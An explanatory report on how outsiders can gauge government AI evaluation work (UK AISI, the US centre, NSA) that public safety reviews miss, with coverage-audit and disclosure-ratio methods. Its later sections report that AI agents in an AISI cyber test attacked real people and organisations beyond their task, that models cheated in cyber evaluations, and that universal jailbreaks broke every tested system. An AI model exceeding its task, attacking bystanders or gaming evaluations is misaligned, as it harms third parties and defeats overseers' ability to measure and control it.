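# Government AI evaluation work that public reviews of AI safety cannot see

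## The government bodies that test AI, and the reviews that survey the field

Several governments test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a chemical weapon or breaking into a computer network unaided. The testers work in civilian institutes, defence agencies, intelligence services and nuclear laboratories. They publish only some of their findings, and the researchers who compile public surveys of AI safety can't see the rest.

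The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the US Commerce Department, has a small unit that does this kind of testing. On May 5, 2026, the unit reported in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models, but it did not name the models. In early June, NIST's list of the unit's public work included only a few evaluations: two run jointly with its British counterpart, and others on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*, from November 2025, covers a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI. Outsiders know very little about the remaining thirty-odd evaluations.

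A reviewer may mistake the short list for all of the government's work and conclude that the government does little. Or the reviewer may attribute every gap in the list to secrecy, when some exist because the reviewer looked in the wrong places.

### What an evaluation is, and why governments run their own

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, what it tends to do, or what a determined user can make it do despite its safeguards (the training and filters that lead it to refuse dangerous requests). *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes how the institute runs these tests. The least laborious method is a set of questions with a marking guide written by domain experts. A second language model grades the answers, and human experts grade some too, so that the testers can calibrate the automatic marks.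 For longer tasks, the testers wrap the model in software that gives it tools and set it a problem, such as finding a "flag", a piece of text hidden in a target computer. Specialists also probe models by hand. Uplift studies, the most laborious method, compare how well people do a task with the model's help and with existing tools such as internet search.

These methods differ in how long they take. Under the institute's pilot scheme, an automated screen takes one to two weeks, including the write-up, while a full exercise with expert probing can take several weeks. Agencies also seem to use the word "evaluation" differently. In *Our Research Agenda*, UK AISI counts more than 80 automated evaluations in its cyber suite alone, each of them a single test. NIST's figure of 40 seems to count whole exercises, each covering one or more models, but NIST did not define the unit or say how deep each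 exercise went, so the two figures should not be compared.

A low score also needs careful interpretation, because testers can miss an ability if they prompt the model badly or give it poor tools. The British staff concede that they are far from drawing out everything a skilled and motivated attacker could. They also think the science is too young for an outside test to certify a model as safe.

AI developers and private evaluators run similar tests, but governments add knowledge of threats. To judge whether a model's chemistry answers matter, a tester needs to know which steps actually delay people who would misuse them, and UK AISI notes that such analysis often requires highly sensitive information about particular routes to harm and threat actors. Governments can also get versions of models that the public never sees. According to NIST, developers frequently supply the American unit with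 versions that have reduced or removed safeguards, so that refusals don't hide the model's capabilities. Developers also supply some models before release, when there is still time to fix faults.

Each of these advantages also gives a government a reason not to publish. A full account of how far a model with its safeguards removed got towards making a pathogen would help someone trying to make one, and results from early access would reveal details of a company's unreleased product. The tests that a government is best placed to run are therefore among the least likely to be published.

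### Who does the testing

A safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The UK government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025, keeping the initials AISI. UK AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and has no direct regulatory powers. It tests models before and after release, and researches safeguards and how to keep AI systems under human control. Its partners include the National Cyber Security Centre, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (the research arm of the Ministry of Defence) and what UK AISI calls "the national security community".

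The American unit has had three names. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, a change that left its primary role more or less the same, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute*. By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), the name Reuters used in CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. It is still legally part of NIST. Its current page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, describes its work as voluntary agreements with developers, "unclassified evaluations" of risks to national security, and assessments of foreign systems. But the agreements of May 2026 also support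 testing in classified environments.

Other agencies take part through TRAINS, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security taskforce, which the centre chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* dates it to November 20, 2024 and lists the first members as the departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security, several of their component agencies, and the National Institutes of Health. They agreed to develop tests together and carry out joint risk assessments and red-teaming exercises (simulated attacks or misuse) in fields from nuclear security to conventional military capability. By May 2026, participants came from more than ten agencies.

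One of those members, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, has since acquired its own testing role. President Trump assigned it in Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The NSA's director decides which AI models count as "covered frontier models", meaning models whose cyber capabilities exceed a classified threshold.

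The Pentagon's other founding member of TRAINS was the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which brings AI into military use. It became the Super Intelligence Office in November 2026 (ExecutiveGov, *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*). DARPA, under the Pentagon, and IARPA, under the Director of National Intelligence, fund outside teams to research the security of AI systems.

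The nuclear laboratories belong to the Department of Energy, which brought ten of its national laboratories into TRAINS. Their expertise covers radiological and nuclear risks, and very few people outside government could write test questions about these risks. NIST gave the number of laboratories but did not name them.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has legal powers that the British and American bodies lack. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand information from developers of general-purpose models and evaluate the models itself. Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and other countries have their own institutes, mostly small, which work with the larger bodies in an international network that first met in San Francisco in November 2024.

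This renaming makes searching harder. "AISI" has meant both the British and the American institute, and "CAISI" can mean the American or the Canadian one. ExecutiveGov reports that an order Trump signed in September 2026 directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" on their websites. A search for the older term can therefore miss federal pages written since then.

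A reviewer wants to know what each of these bodies is able to test, given its staff, money, computing power, access to models and expertise. This capacity is separate from how much the body publishes. In June 2026 the Wall Street Journal, in a report carried by the Hindustan Times as *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, cited people familiar with the matter who said that administration officials had told the American centre to stop issuing public assessments, while it went on evaluating models internally. If they are right, the centre could publish nothing and still be able to test as much as before.

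### What field reviews are for

A field review is a periodic public survey of who is doing what in technical AI safety, compiled mainly from published work. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* (2025) is a well-known example, the third in an annual series from the research consultancy Arb Research. It sorts about 800 links by research agenda. For each agenda, it gives a short theory of how the work might help, lists some of the people working on it, and often includes the funders and standing criticisms. It is meant to help newcomers find their way around the field and help everyone else look up a half-remembered project or find the right person to ask.

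People also use such reviews to judge where the field is busy and where it is neglected. Published papers are a poor guide to the total effort on weapons evaluations, because governments hold the relevant knowledge and have the strongest reasons not to publish in that area. A grant-maker who sees that the review files six papers under evaluations for weapons of mass destruction and 34 under capability evaluations might conclude that hardly anyone works on the former, but that may be true only of published papers within the review's scope. Arb Research's compilers use only public information and write that they are therefore "off by some additional unknown factor".

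### Why a reader does not see the work

Some government testing is classified, so the law restricts it to people with a security clearance and a need to know. The benchmarking process in Executive Order 14409 is one example. The public knows that the President ordered it and which officials are responsible, but not the tests, the threshold or the scores. Developers may not know these details either. Breaking Defense (2026) reports that a company cannot opt out of the NSA's assessment and that officials will tell it the outcome only "as appropriate".

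Other work is unclassified, but an agreement with a developer, a statute or the body's own policy keeps the results confidential. The American centre's earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* reports that these agreements made no provision for public transparency about the testing. Executive Order 14409 allows developers to volunteer a covered model, under nondisclosure terms, for up to 30 days before it goes to other trusted partners. In Europe, the AI Act obliges the Commission to protect trade secrets that it learns of in its work. Unlike with classified work, a developer can often choose to disclose its own side of a confidential test, and some do.

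Testers may also release scores but hold back the test itself. If the questions circulate, developers can train on them, deliberately or by accident, and later scores mean less. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions that the company Scale AI developed with the American centre. Scale reported models were generally about 50% accurate on questions with both harmless and harmful uses, and the best reached roughly 67%. Its policy head, Max Fenkell, said the data is held out because models "overfit" to widely distributed tests. Scale has a commercial interest in private tests, but the worry is common in machine learning. Without the questions, outsiders cannot check whether they measure what Scale claims.

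Government bodies also publish some work only in outline. The UK institute names dual-use science, meaning scientific skill that could serve medicine or weapons, as one of its six risk domains, but UK AISI's agenda states in a footnote that it will not cover the details. The public therefore learns that a research programme exists but very little about its methods.

The last reason is that a reviewer can leave out a report that a government body has published openly, either because the search missed it or because it falls outside the review's scope. Arb Research excludes security, misuse and general capability evaluations. It applies those exclusions loosely, as its headings on capabilities and weapons show, but a compiler who applied them strictly would have good grounds to omit NIST's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a public assessment of a Chinese model's capabilities. A reader who didn't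 find that evaluation in a review could easily assume that the government had kept it secret.

A test can be invisible to reviews for more than one of these reasons. For example, NSA staff might run a classified benchmark on a model that its developer lent under a nondisclosure agreement, and declassifying the benchmark would not release the developer's information. A wider search will recover a report that a review failed to collect, but not a classified score.

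### How far the record goes

Because so many results are unavailable, reviewers often have to describe work from indirect signs, which are easy to overinterpret. They can guard against this by stating the level of evidence, meaning how far the public record goes for a particular piece of work. The four levels are ordered, funded, carried out, and result known.

The NSA's benchmark is at the first stage. The White House text of Trump's order gave the agencies 60 days from June 2, 2026 to develop it, so it was due by August 1. From the order alone, a reviewer can tell that the agencies were instructed to develop the benchmark and when it was due, but not whether anyone met the deadline. The order is also subject to available appropriations.

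Budgets are better evidence, though they are rarely specific. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, put the American centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its UK counterpart's budget. A few months earlier, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* had put the UK budget at almost six times the American one, so the ratio is approximate. A budget of this sort is evidence that the centre can pay some staff and run some tests, but it does not show which models they tested.

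The centre itself reported finishing the 40-odd evaluations mentioned at the start of this section's comparison. Its report is good evidence that the testing took place, but it doesn't show whether the models did well or badly.

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) is an example of a known result. The 21-page document covers a Chinese open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download. The centre judged the model's general capabilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model about six months older, and its cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6. It also found that the model's safeguards allowed it to help develop cyber exploits. NIST published the summary, *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on July 17, some weeks after the reported instruction to stop publishing. Readers can examine the methods behind a known result and disagree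 with its conclusions, which is impossible at the other three levels.

Occasionally the public record shows both the order for an evaluation and its result. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan directed the centre to evaluate Chinese frontier models and publish its findings, and NIST presented its DeepSeek evaluation as a response to that directive. The early agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI included no comparable requirement to publish. That difference probably partly explains why Chinese models feature so heavily in the centre's public reports, and is a reason not to treat those reports as a fair sample of the models it has tested.

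## Checking what a review's search missed before blaming secrecy

Public documents are enough to check whether a field review's compilers missed a government evaluation or ruled it out, so it makes sense to do this before suspecting secrecy. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* suits this check well because its compilers published their search terms, code and the pool of links they considered.

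### How the compilers found their papers

Arb Research covered the twelve months to November 30, 2025, with a few exceptions. It collected every paper on arXiv, the preprint server, whose title or abstract contained "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability", and all papers by about 120 AI safety researchers. It also collected every post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical alignment research, and every post filed under AI on LessWrong, a larger connected forum. It searched a year of Twitter less systematically, and looked through the pages of several conferences and workshops.

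This produced about 3,300 candidate links. A language model sorted them by relevance and research agenda, but it made systematic omissions, so the compilers used it only for a cautious first cut and went through the rest by hand. They kept about 800 links. They spent about two hours on each entry and say that they are specialists in almost none of the subjects. (Their notes on method also give lower figures, about 700 links kept from more than 2,000, so an auditor should count from the data files.)

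A government report can drop out at any point in this process. If a ministry posts a PDF only on its own website, searches of arXiv and the forums won't find it. A paper on "AI security", the phrase in the British institute's current name, may not contain any of the three search phrases. Specialists in chemical weapons or network intrusion are probably not among the 120 researchers whose papers the compilers tracked. Even if a link reaches the manual pass, the compilers may reject it as out of scope, since they also exclude standards, legislation and automated cybersecurity.

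Arb Research warns that the omission of a paper or researcher "is not strong negative evidence about their relevance". Such an omission is even weaker evidence that a government has hidden something.

### Where government bodies appear

The review gives several companies their own headings, with 21 outputs under Anthropic, 14 under Google DeepMind and 13 under OpenAI. No government body has a heading. Governments appear mostly in the lines that name funders, as in these entries:

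| Heading | Outputs under the heading | Government body named | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearning (removing specific knowledge from a model) | 18 | UK AISI; Canadian AI Safety Institute | Funders |
| Weapons evaluations | 6 | UK AISI | Funder |
| Situational-awareness evaluations | 11 | UK AISI | Funder |
| Sandbagging evaluations (does a model underperform on purpose?) | 9 | UK government, through AISI | Funder |
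| Deception evaluations | 13 | National Natural Science Foundation of China | Funder |
| Aligning to context | 8 | ARIA, a British government research agency | Funder |
| Guaranteed-safe AI | 5 | ARIA | Participant |

The output counts cover everything under a heading, regardless of who paid for it. The funding line for the six weapons papers also lists Meta, Scale AI and several universities, and Arb Research does not collect funding amounts. So the table shows where governments are involved, but not how much of the work is theirs.

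Government authors are harder to spot than government funders. An entry such as Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2025) lists papers by title and author, without employers. Under self-replication, the review lists three outputs and thirteen names. The first ten names match, in order, the UK AISI researchers who wrote *RepliBench* (Black, Stickland and colleagues). *RepliBench* breaks autonomous replication into component skills and provides tests for them. A reader who didn't recognise the names could easily miss that a government body had done the work.

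Searching the review by name causes other errors. Three of the table's funding lines still call the British body the "UK AI Safety Institute", so a search of those funding lines for "AI Security Institute" finds only the sandbagging entry. A search for "CAISI" finds the Canadian institute, under unlearning. Matching items by link is safer than matching by title. A commenter from AE Studio, a company whose research the review covers, reported that three of the company's listed outputs had correct links but titles that matched no real paper, and suspected that a language model had made up the titles.

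### The International AI Safety Report

Government backing might help a review find more of this work, and the International AI Safety Report has had such backing from the start. UK AISI coordinated the interim edition of May 2024. A later update, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), which covers how researchers, companies and governments manage AI risks, lists a contact address at the department that houses AISI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the project. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated representatives to an expert panel that advised him on the content of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

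The panel gave only technical feedback, and a government can comment on a draft without supplying any test results. An adviser who knew of a classified result might steer Bengio's team away from a mistaken claim, but readers couldn't tell that this had happened. The panel's membership is therefore no evidence that the report draws on unpublished government findings, and a danger's absence from the report doesn't mean that governments have tested for it and found nothing.

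An auditor can still find leads in the report by following its citations for each claim about government testing. If a citation leads to a public document, that document belongs on the list of published work. Any claim without a public document behind it is worth asking the secretariat about.

### Auditing a review's coverage

A coverage audit measures how much of a government body's published work a review picked up. The auditor first sets a rule for counting, because one piece of work can produce a paper, a blog post and a press release. The auditor then uses the body's own pages to list everything it published during the period the review covers. It also helps to separate work that the body's staff wrote, work they wrote with others, and work the body only paid for.

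The next step is to mark each item that the review includes, matching by link. The auditor can then compute recall, a measure from the study of search engines:

recall = published items that the review includes ÷ all items the body published in the window

Finally, the auditor gives each omission one main reason, taking the first that applies: it was outside the review's scope, it came out too late in the window for the search to catch it, or it appeared in an unusual venue that the compilers didn't search. If none of these applies, the compilers overlooked it. Following this order prevents double counting of items such as a standards draft on an obscure server, which could otherwise be counted under two reasons.

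Suppose, with invented numbers, that an institute published 30 items and the review includes 12. Recall is 12 ÷ 30, or 40%. Of the 18 omissions, 8 are out of scope, 2 came out too late, 3 appeared in unusual venues and the compilers overlooked 5. If the auditor counts only the 22 items within scope, recall rises to 12 ÷ 22, or about 55%. Both figures are worth reporting, because the first measures how much of the institute's public work the review covers and the second is a fairer measure of how well the compilers did the job they set themselves.

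Because Arb Research published its candidate links, an auditor of the Shallow Review can check whether each overlooked item was missing from the candidate pool or was removed in screening. Suppose 3 of the 5 never entered the pool and the compilers screened out the other 2. Better search terms might have caught the first 3, but the compilers would need to change how they screen to include the other 2.

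A first estimate of recall will usually be too high, because items that are hard to find tend to be missing from both the auditor's list and the review. If a second search through obscure servers turned up 10 more items, none of them in the review, recall in the invented case would fall to 12 ÷ 40, or 30%. Recall also covers only published work. A review could include everything an institute published, for a recall of 100%, even if the institute left most of its tests unpublished. Estimating the unpublished share takes other methods.

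### The British institute's list for 2025

UK AISI is a good body to audit because it keeps a long public blog. AISI published 27 posts on the blog between November 30, 2024 and November 30, 2025. An undated post on evaluating scientific assistants appears between posts dated November 19 and December 18, 2024, so it may have been published before or after November 30.

Judging by titles and summaries, seven of the 27 posts closely match headings in the Shallow Review. Three are about control, which means getting useful work out of an AI system that may be trying to subvert its overseers. The other four cover self-replication, data poisoning, the risks of open-weight models, and tests of Anthropic's models for misalignment. Four more posts, one on chatbots and voters, one on AI-enabled crime, and two on the resilience of society, look out of scope. The remaining 16 are harder to place and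 include statistical methods for evaluations, software tools, safeguards against misuse, and news about the institute itself.

The benchmark from Black and colleagues appears by name in the review's self-replication entry. To calculate recall, an auditor would have to look up the links for the other 26 posts in the review's data and decide whether to count posts or papers. The two counts could differ a good deal, because one post from February 2025 announced several papers on safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe in a given setting), and another previewed the institute's research at that year's NeurIPS conference.

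The institute's annual summary is a useful cross-check on such a list. The institute's director, Beaumont (2025), wrote *Our 2025 year in review* to mark the year's achievements, so it may help to find a missing item but is a poor guide to what the institute left unpublished. A fuller audit of British work would also cover the institute's partners. AISI names the Laboratory for AI Security Research as one, and that laboratory's output would not appear on the institute's blog unless the two worked together.

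The institute published seven posts in December 2025, just after the review's window closed. One reported tests of methods for detecting sandbagging, and another reported tests of monitors for AI coding agents. The review has a heading for each subject. On December 18, the institute announced AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its first public analysis of trends in the tests it had run since November 2023, which missed the window by 18 days. These items are not omissions, and an auditor should keep them on a separate list for the next annual review.

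### Places that reviewers seldom search

Some government work is public but in places where few AI researchers look. These places differ in how much a reader can establish about a test, from the fact that it was ordered to its result.

Procurement notices are often the earliest sign of government evaluation work. Britain publishes larger public contracts on its Find a Tender service, and US agencies advertise theirs on SAM.gov. A tender for biology test questions or secure computing shows that an agency planned to buy them, and an award notice shows that it committed money, but neither shows that anyone ran a test.

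A reviewer can learn about methods from draft standards and guidelines. NIST regularly releases drafts for public comment, and a draft on how to run an evaluation may describe practices that NIST staff already use.

Parliamentary committees publish written evidence and transcripts in which officials answer questions about staff, budgets and access to models. Public auditors, such as Britain's National Audit Office and the US Government Accountability Office, can examine records closed to outsiders. Their reports are good sources on whether a programme spent its money and did the work, though they rarely contain model scores.

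The Department of Energy collects the US nuclear laboratories' unclassified technical reports on OSTI.gov, and the Pentagon's equivalent is the Defense Technical Information Center. Either may hold a full result under a title that never mentions AI safety. Laboratory staff are more likely to write about "large language models" and "nonproliferation", so a reviewer will do better searching for those terms, or for the names of particular models, than for the phrases Arb Research used.

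A well-known result can appear in more than one place. For example, the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* is on GOV.UK, while the report itself and a post on its main findings are on the institute's site. An auditor should count the three as one piece of work.

### Two opposite mistakes

A poor search can lead a reviewer to call overlooked work secret. A compiler who applies strict inclusion rules could leave out the joint British and American test of OpenAI's o1 model, as with NIST's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking. The two institutes published the o1 test on December 18, 2024, well inside the Shallow Review's window. Anyone can download it, but someone who relied on the review alone might spend months on a freedom-of-information request to get it.

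A reviewer can also make the opposite mistake and treat a category as empty when nobody collected it. None of the 27 British posts has chemistry or biology in its title or summary, although some may touch on them. Even after a complete search of the blog at the end of November 2025, a reviewer might have concluded that the institute did little in those fields. Yet the UK government's factsheet lists biology and chemistry assistance among the areas covered by two years of testing. The tests were under way during the review's window, but the public analysis came out afterwards.

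A reviewer can avoid both mistakes by asking for positive evidence. Before calling work withheld, a reviewer should have some sign that it exists, such as an order, a budget line or an official's statement, and should have searched the likely venues without finding it. Before calling a category empty, a reviewer needs good reason to think that any work in it would have become public. If neither condition holds, the reviewer can accurately say only that they found nothing. The *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* already lists organisations in this position under the heading "Orgs without public outputs this year". Its compilers say they know of no public technical safety output from these organisations, but that the organisations are otherwise active.

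## Comparing what safety institutes test with what they publish

UK AISI has said more than once that it withholds results, which is better evidence of hidden work than any gap in a review. It also publishes a good deal, so outsiders can compare its published results with what it has disclosed about the scale of its testing.

### The British institute's stated policy

According to AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* (2024), the institute keeps the details of its methods confidential to prevent manipulation, presumably by developers who could otherwise tune a model to the tests. It aims to publish "a select portion" of its results and restricts proprietary, sensitive and national-security material. AISI's *The AI Safety Institute reflects on its first year* (November 2024) states that the institute cannot release all its results because they often contain sensitive material.

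"Sensitive" could cover a company's trade secrets as easily as the steps towards a weapon. AISI gave no rule in either passage for choosing what to release, so a reader who notices a missing result can't tell whether AISI withheld it to protect the public, a developer or its own tests.

A model may be missing from AISI's publications because AISI never tested it. In February 2024, AISI said that it could not evaluate every released model. It chose models by estimated risk, based on factors such as the computing power used to train them and how accessible they were expected to be.

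AISI has since loosened its rule about disclosing methods. It released its testing software, Inspect, in April 2024 and dozens of ready-made evaluations that November. By December 2025, it claimed an exception only for the methods behind high-risk tasks, citing misuse. A reviewer who quoted the 2024 policy as current would overstate how secret AISI's methods are. The policy on results seems to have changed less, although the form in which AISI publishes them has changed a lot.

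### What readers can check in each kind of publication

AISI didn't name the models in its first published figures. In February 2024 it reported that the accuracy of a set of language models on 101 microbiology questions had risen from about 5% to 60% between 2021 and 2023. In May, AISI (2024) published fuller results, which covered leading models' cyber, chemical, biological and agent capabilities and how well their safeguards held up, but it again withheld the models' names. Readers could learn how the institute tested and how widely models differed, but they couldn't compare a score with the developer's own figure or check its plausibility by running a similar test on the same model.

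The *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 pools results from two years of work on more than 30 systems. It gives much more detail on some subjects than the 2024 posts but still doesn't name models or companies. For example, AISI wrote two private sets of more than 280 open-ended questions each, one in biology and one in chemistry. Experts with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38% in biology and 48% in chemistry, and the report charts how far models have since passed those scores. The report also describes a study in which people without scientific training wrote laboratory protocols. Those who used a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9) of producing a feasible protocol, compared with people who used only the internet. Readers can judge the precision of that estimate from the interval, but they don't know which models the participants used.

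Pooling also limits what the charts can show. Many plot a line for the best performance so far, which rises only when a new model beats the record. The line alone doesn't show how many models fell short, or by how much. The charts place each model at its original release date, so a knowledgeable reader might guess which model a step represents, but the guess could be wrong because AISI sometimes tested a later version than the one released on that date. AISI says the report is meant to show trends, not to compare developers. It adds that its scores may be too low, partly because it often lacks the access needed to train a model further.

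Outsiders can still check whether a trend is plausible. AISI used a method from METR, a non-profit evaluator, to estimate that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. AISI compared this trend with the one METR had found by applying the same method to other kinds of task. That comparison would expose a badly mistaken trend, but not an error about one model.

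In 2026 AISI began publishing cyber results for named models more often. Its posts include evaluations of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and an assessment of Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 conducted jointly with the American centre. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks. In another post, AISI reported that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. That gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025.

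Naming the model makes a result much easier to check, because the developer can dispute it and other evaluators with access to the model can run their own tests. Findings on open-weight models are the easiest to check, since anyone with enough computing power can download the models. But outsiders without AISI's tasks can only test whether other tasks give similar results.

Some of the 2026 posts also affect how to read AISI's other scores. In July AISI reported that it had found models cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Readers who had seen only the final scores could not have discovered this, because finding it requires the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what an agent did. Another post showed that raising the limit on computing power changes both an agent's measured ability and the apparent speed of progress.

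### Reports of failures in the institute's own tests

AISI chooses what it publishes, and in August 2026 it published an account of several of its own mistakes. Its *Incident Report* describes how, in late July, some AI agents in a cyber evaluation went beyond their task and acted against real people and organisations on the internet. AISI had run the exercise 122 times across seven models. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The attempts failed, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

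AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters to measure the models' full abilities. It admitted it had not reconsidered the risk of internet access quickly enough as models improved. It had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran, and general security monitoring detected the activity afterwards. In some runs, AISI had also misconfigured the task prompt, so the agent wrongly believed it could not succeed within the rules. AISI said it intended to work with METR on an independent review, whose scope the two were still discussing.

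The disclosure is only limited evidence of candour, because the story might well have come out anyway. The agents had acted in public on a software-sharing site, members of the public had noticed, and AISI had to notify the site and the people affected. Publication also had some appeal for the government. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told The Indian Express that finding and sharing such behaviour was exactly what AISI was set up to do. Out-Law, a legal news service, noted that some commentators wondered whether such incidents were a stunt to show off the power of the developers' tools.

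AISI's admissions about its own set-up are stronger evidence, because outsiders might have traced the agents' actions but could hardly have discovered the misconfigured prompts or the outdated judgement about internet access. AISI also released a 35-page technical report, which lets specialists assess its explanation in more detail than the blog post does.

AISI kept publishing on the subject through the autumn. On September 28 it reported that GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models. Three days later, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explained that the institute had paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after the incident, tightened internet controls, added live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and that most evaluation work could now resume.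 This gives anyone tracking capacity a rare dated record of a government body cutting back its testing and then resuming it.

AISI published its analysis of the model's behaviour on October 23. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that the model continued even when AISI told it the target was a real person unconnected with the test. Anthropic released a separate analysis the same day. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed the episode from one point in the transcript, and that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. Readers can compare these accounts from two organisations with different interests, which they can't do with AISI's pooled results.

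The incident also exposed part of AISI's ordinary workload. Without it, the public might never have heard of the exercise, which AISI called routine and said was meant to compare a new simulated network with an old one. AISI's post names only two of the seven models and gives no ordinary capability scores.

### Working out a disclosure ratio

The disclosure ratio is the number of evaluations a body has published divided by the number it has completed. AISI doesn't publish a count of completed evaluations, so the nearest available figure uses models. In its first year AISI evaluated 16. By late October 2024 UK AISI had reported results for four, and had also carried out "several" pre-deployment tests that it did not count publicly. The first-year ratio by models is then:

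models with published results ÷ models evaluated = 4 ÷ 16 = 25%

AISI and the American institute published a joint report on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on November 19, six days after AISI gave the total of 16. If that model was one of the 16, the share of models with published results rises to 5 of 16, or about 31%. AISI named only that one of the five, so the share with named results is about 6%. These figures exclude the models tested on the 101 microbiology questions, because AISI didn't say how many models there were.

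Counting models instead of tests makes the share an institute publishes look larger. If it tests one model in four domains and publishes only the cyber result, the ratio is 100% by models but 25% by tests. The choice of what to count has a larger effect on the two-year record. If every system pooled in the Trends Report counts as published, the ratio could approach 100% of the 30 or more systems, though AISI cautions that the report may leave out recent models. If only named models count, the ratio is less than 17%, because the titles and summaries of AISI's posts up to the report's release name only five: the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI's o1, and three Claude models in a post on misalignment. This count covers only blog posts, and AISI's research papers may name other models.

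AISI did not break down either total by domain, so no true ratio can be calculated for any single domain. The table shows what AISI's posts up to October 26, 2026 establish. The named results come from titles and summaries for 2025 and 2026, and the unnamed results come mainly from the Trends Report.

| Domain | Results with models named, 2025–26 | Results without names | Tests completed |
|---|---|---|---|
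| Cyber | Capability results for at least five models, all in 2026 | Success rates by difficulty; length of task completed | Unknown |
| Chemistry and biology | None | Expert comparisons; protocol writing; laboratory troubleshooting | Unknown |
| Autonomy | Behaviour of at least five models, but no replication scores | Software tasks; 11 of the 20 tests in *RepliBench* | Unknown |
| Safeguards | None | Expert time needed to defeat safeguards | Unknown |

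AISI has published enough named results in cyber for a reader to follow several leading models. The July exercise shows that it also runs tests it doesn't report in that form. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that, as part of its investigation, AISI had so far scanned around 40,000 transcripts of past evaluations.

Those transcripts can't supply the missing denominator because they can't be converted into a number of evaluations. If every exercise had 122 runs, as July's did, 40,000 transcripts would cover about 330 exercises. If AISI instead ran a suite of 80 automated cyber tests on each model, repeating each test its usual ten times, it would produce 800 transcripts per model, and 40,000 would cover only 50 models. The figure does show that AISI has kept records of a large amount of testing, though outsiders can read very few of them.

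The gap between how much AISI publishes about its results and how much it publishes about which models it tested is widest in chemistry and biology. The two joint reports with the American institute in late 2024 covered biology for named models. Since then, no title or summary of an AISI post has named the model behind a chemical or biological capability result. Two posts from October 26, 2026 cover safeguards for open-weight biological models and whether coding agents can rebuild published biological tools. In the Trends Report, AISI said it hoped to release more of its research on how people use models in the laboratory. Neither October summary mentions results from that research, so a reviewer could follow up on that stated hope.

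AISI discloses more about its autonomy tasks than about the scores, since it has published its self-replication benchmark, *RepliBench*. The Trends Report includes 11 of the benchmark's tests, on which the best success rate rose from under 5% in early 2023 to more than 60% by summer 2025. AISI also reports on how named models behave, as in its work on misalignment and on GPT-6 Astra, but those posts measure what a model tends to do, not how well it can act alone.

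Safeguards are an unusual case because AISI has published one finding that covers every test it had run. By December 2025, it had found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system tested. Readers don't know which systems these were, how many there were, or, apart from a few unnamed examples, how hard each was to break. In two tests six months apart, an expert needed about 10 minutes to break one model and more than seven hours to break the other.

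In September 2025, AISI posted about its safeguard work with Anthropic and OpenAI and sent readers to the companies' websites for the details. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes joint attacks on its safeguards against biological misuse. A count based only on AISI's site would miss what the companies disclosed.

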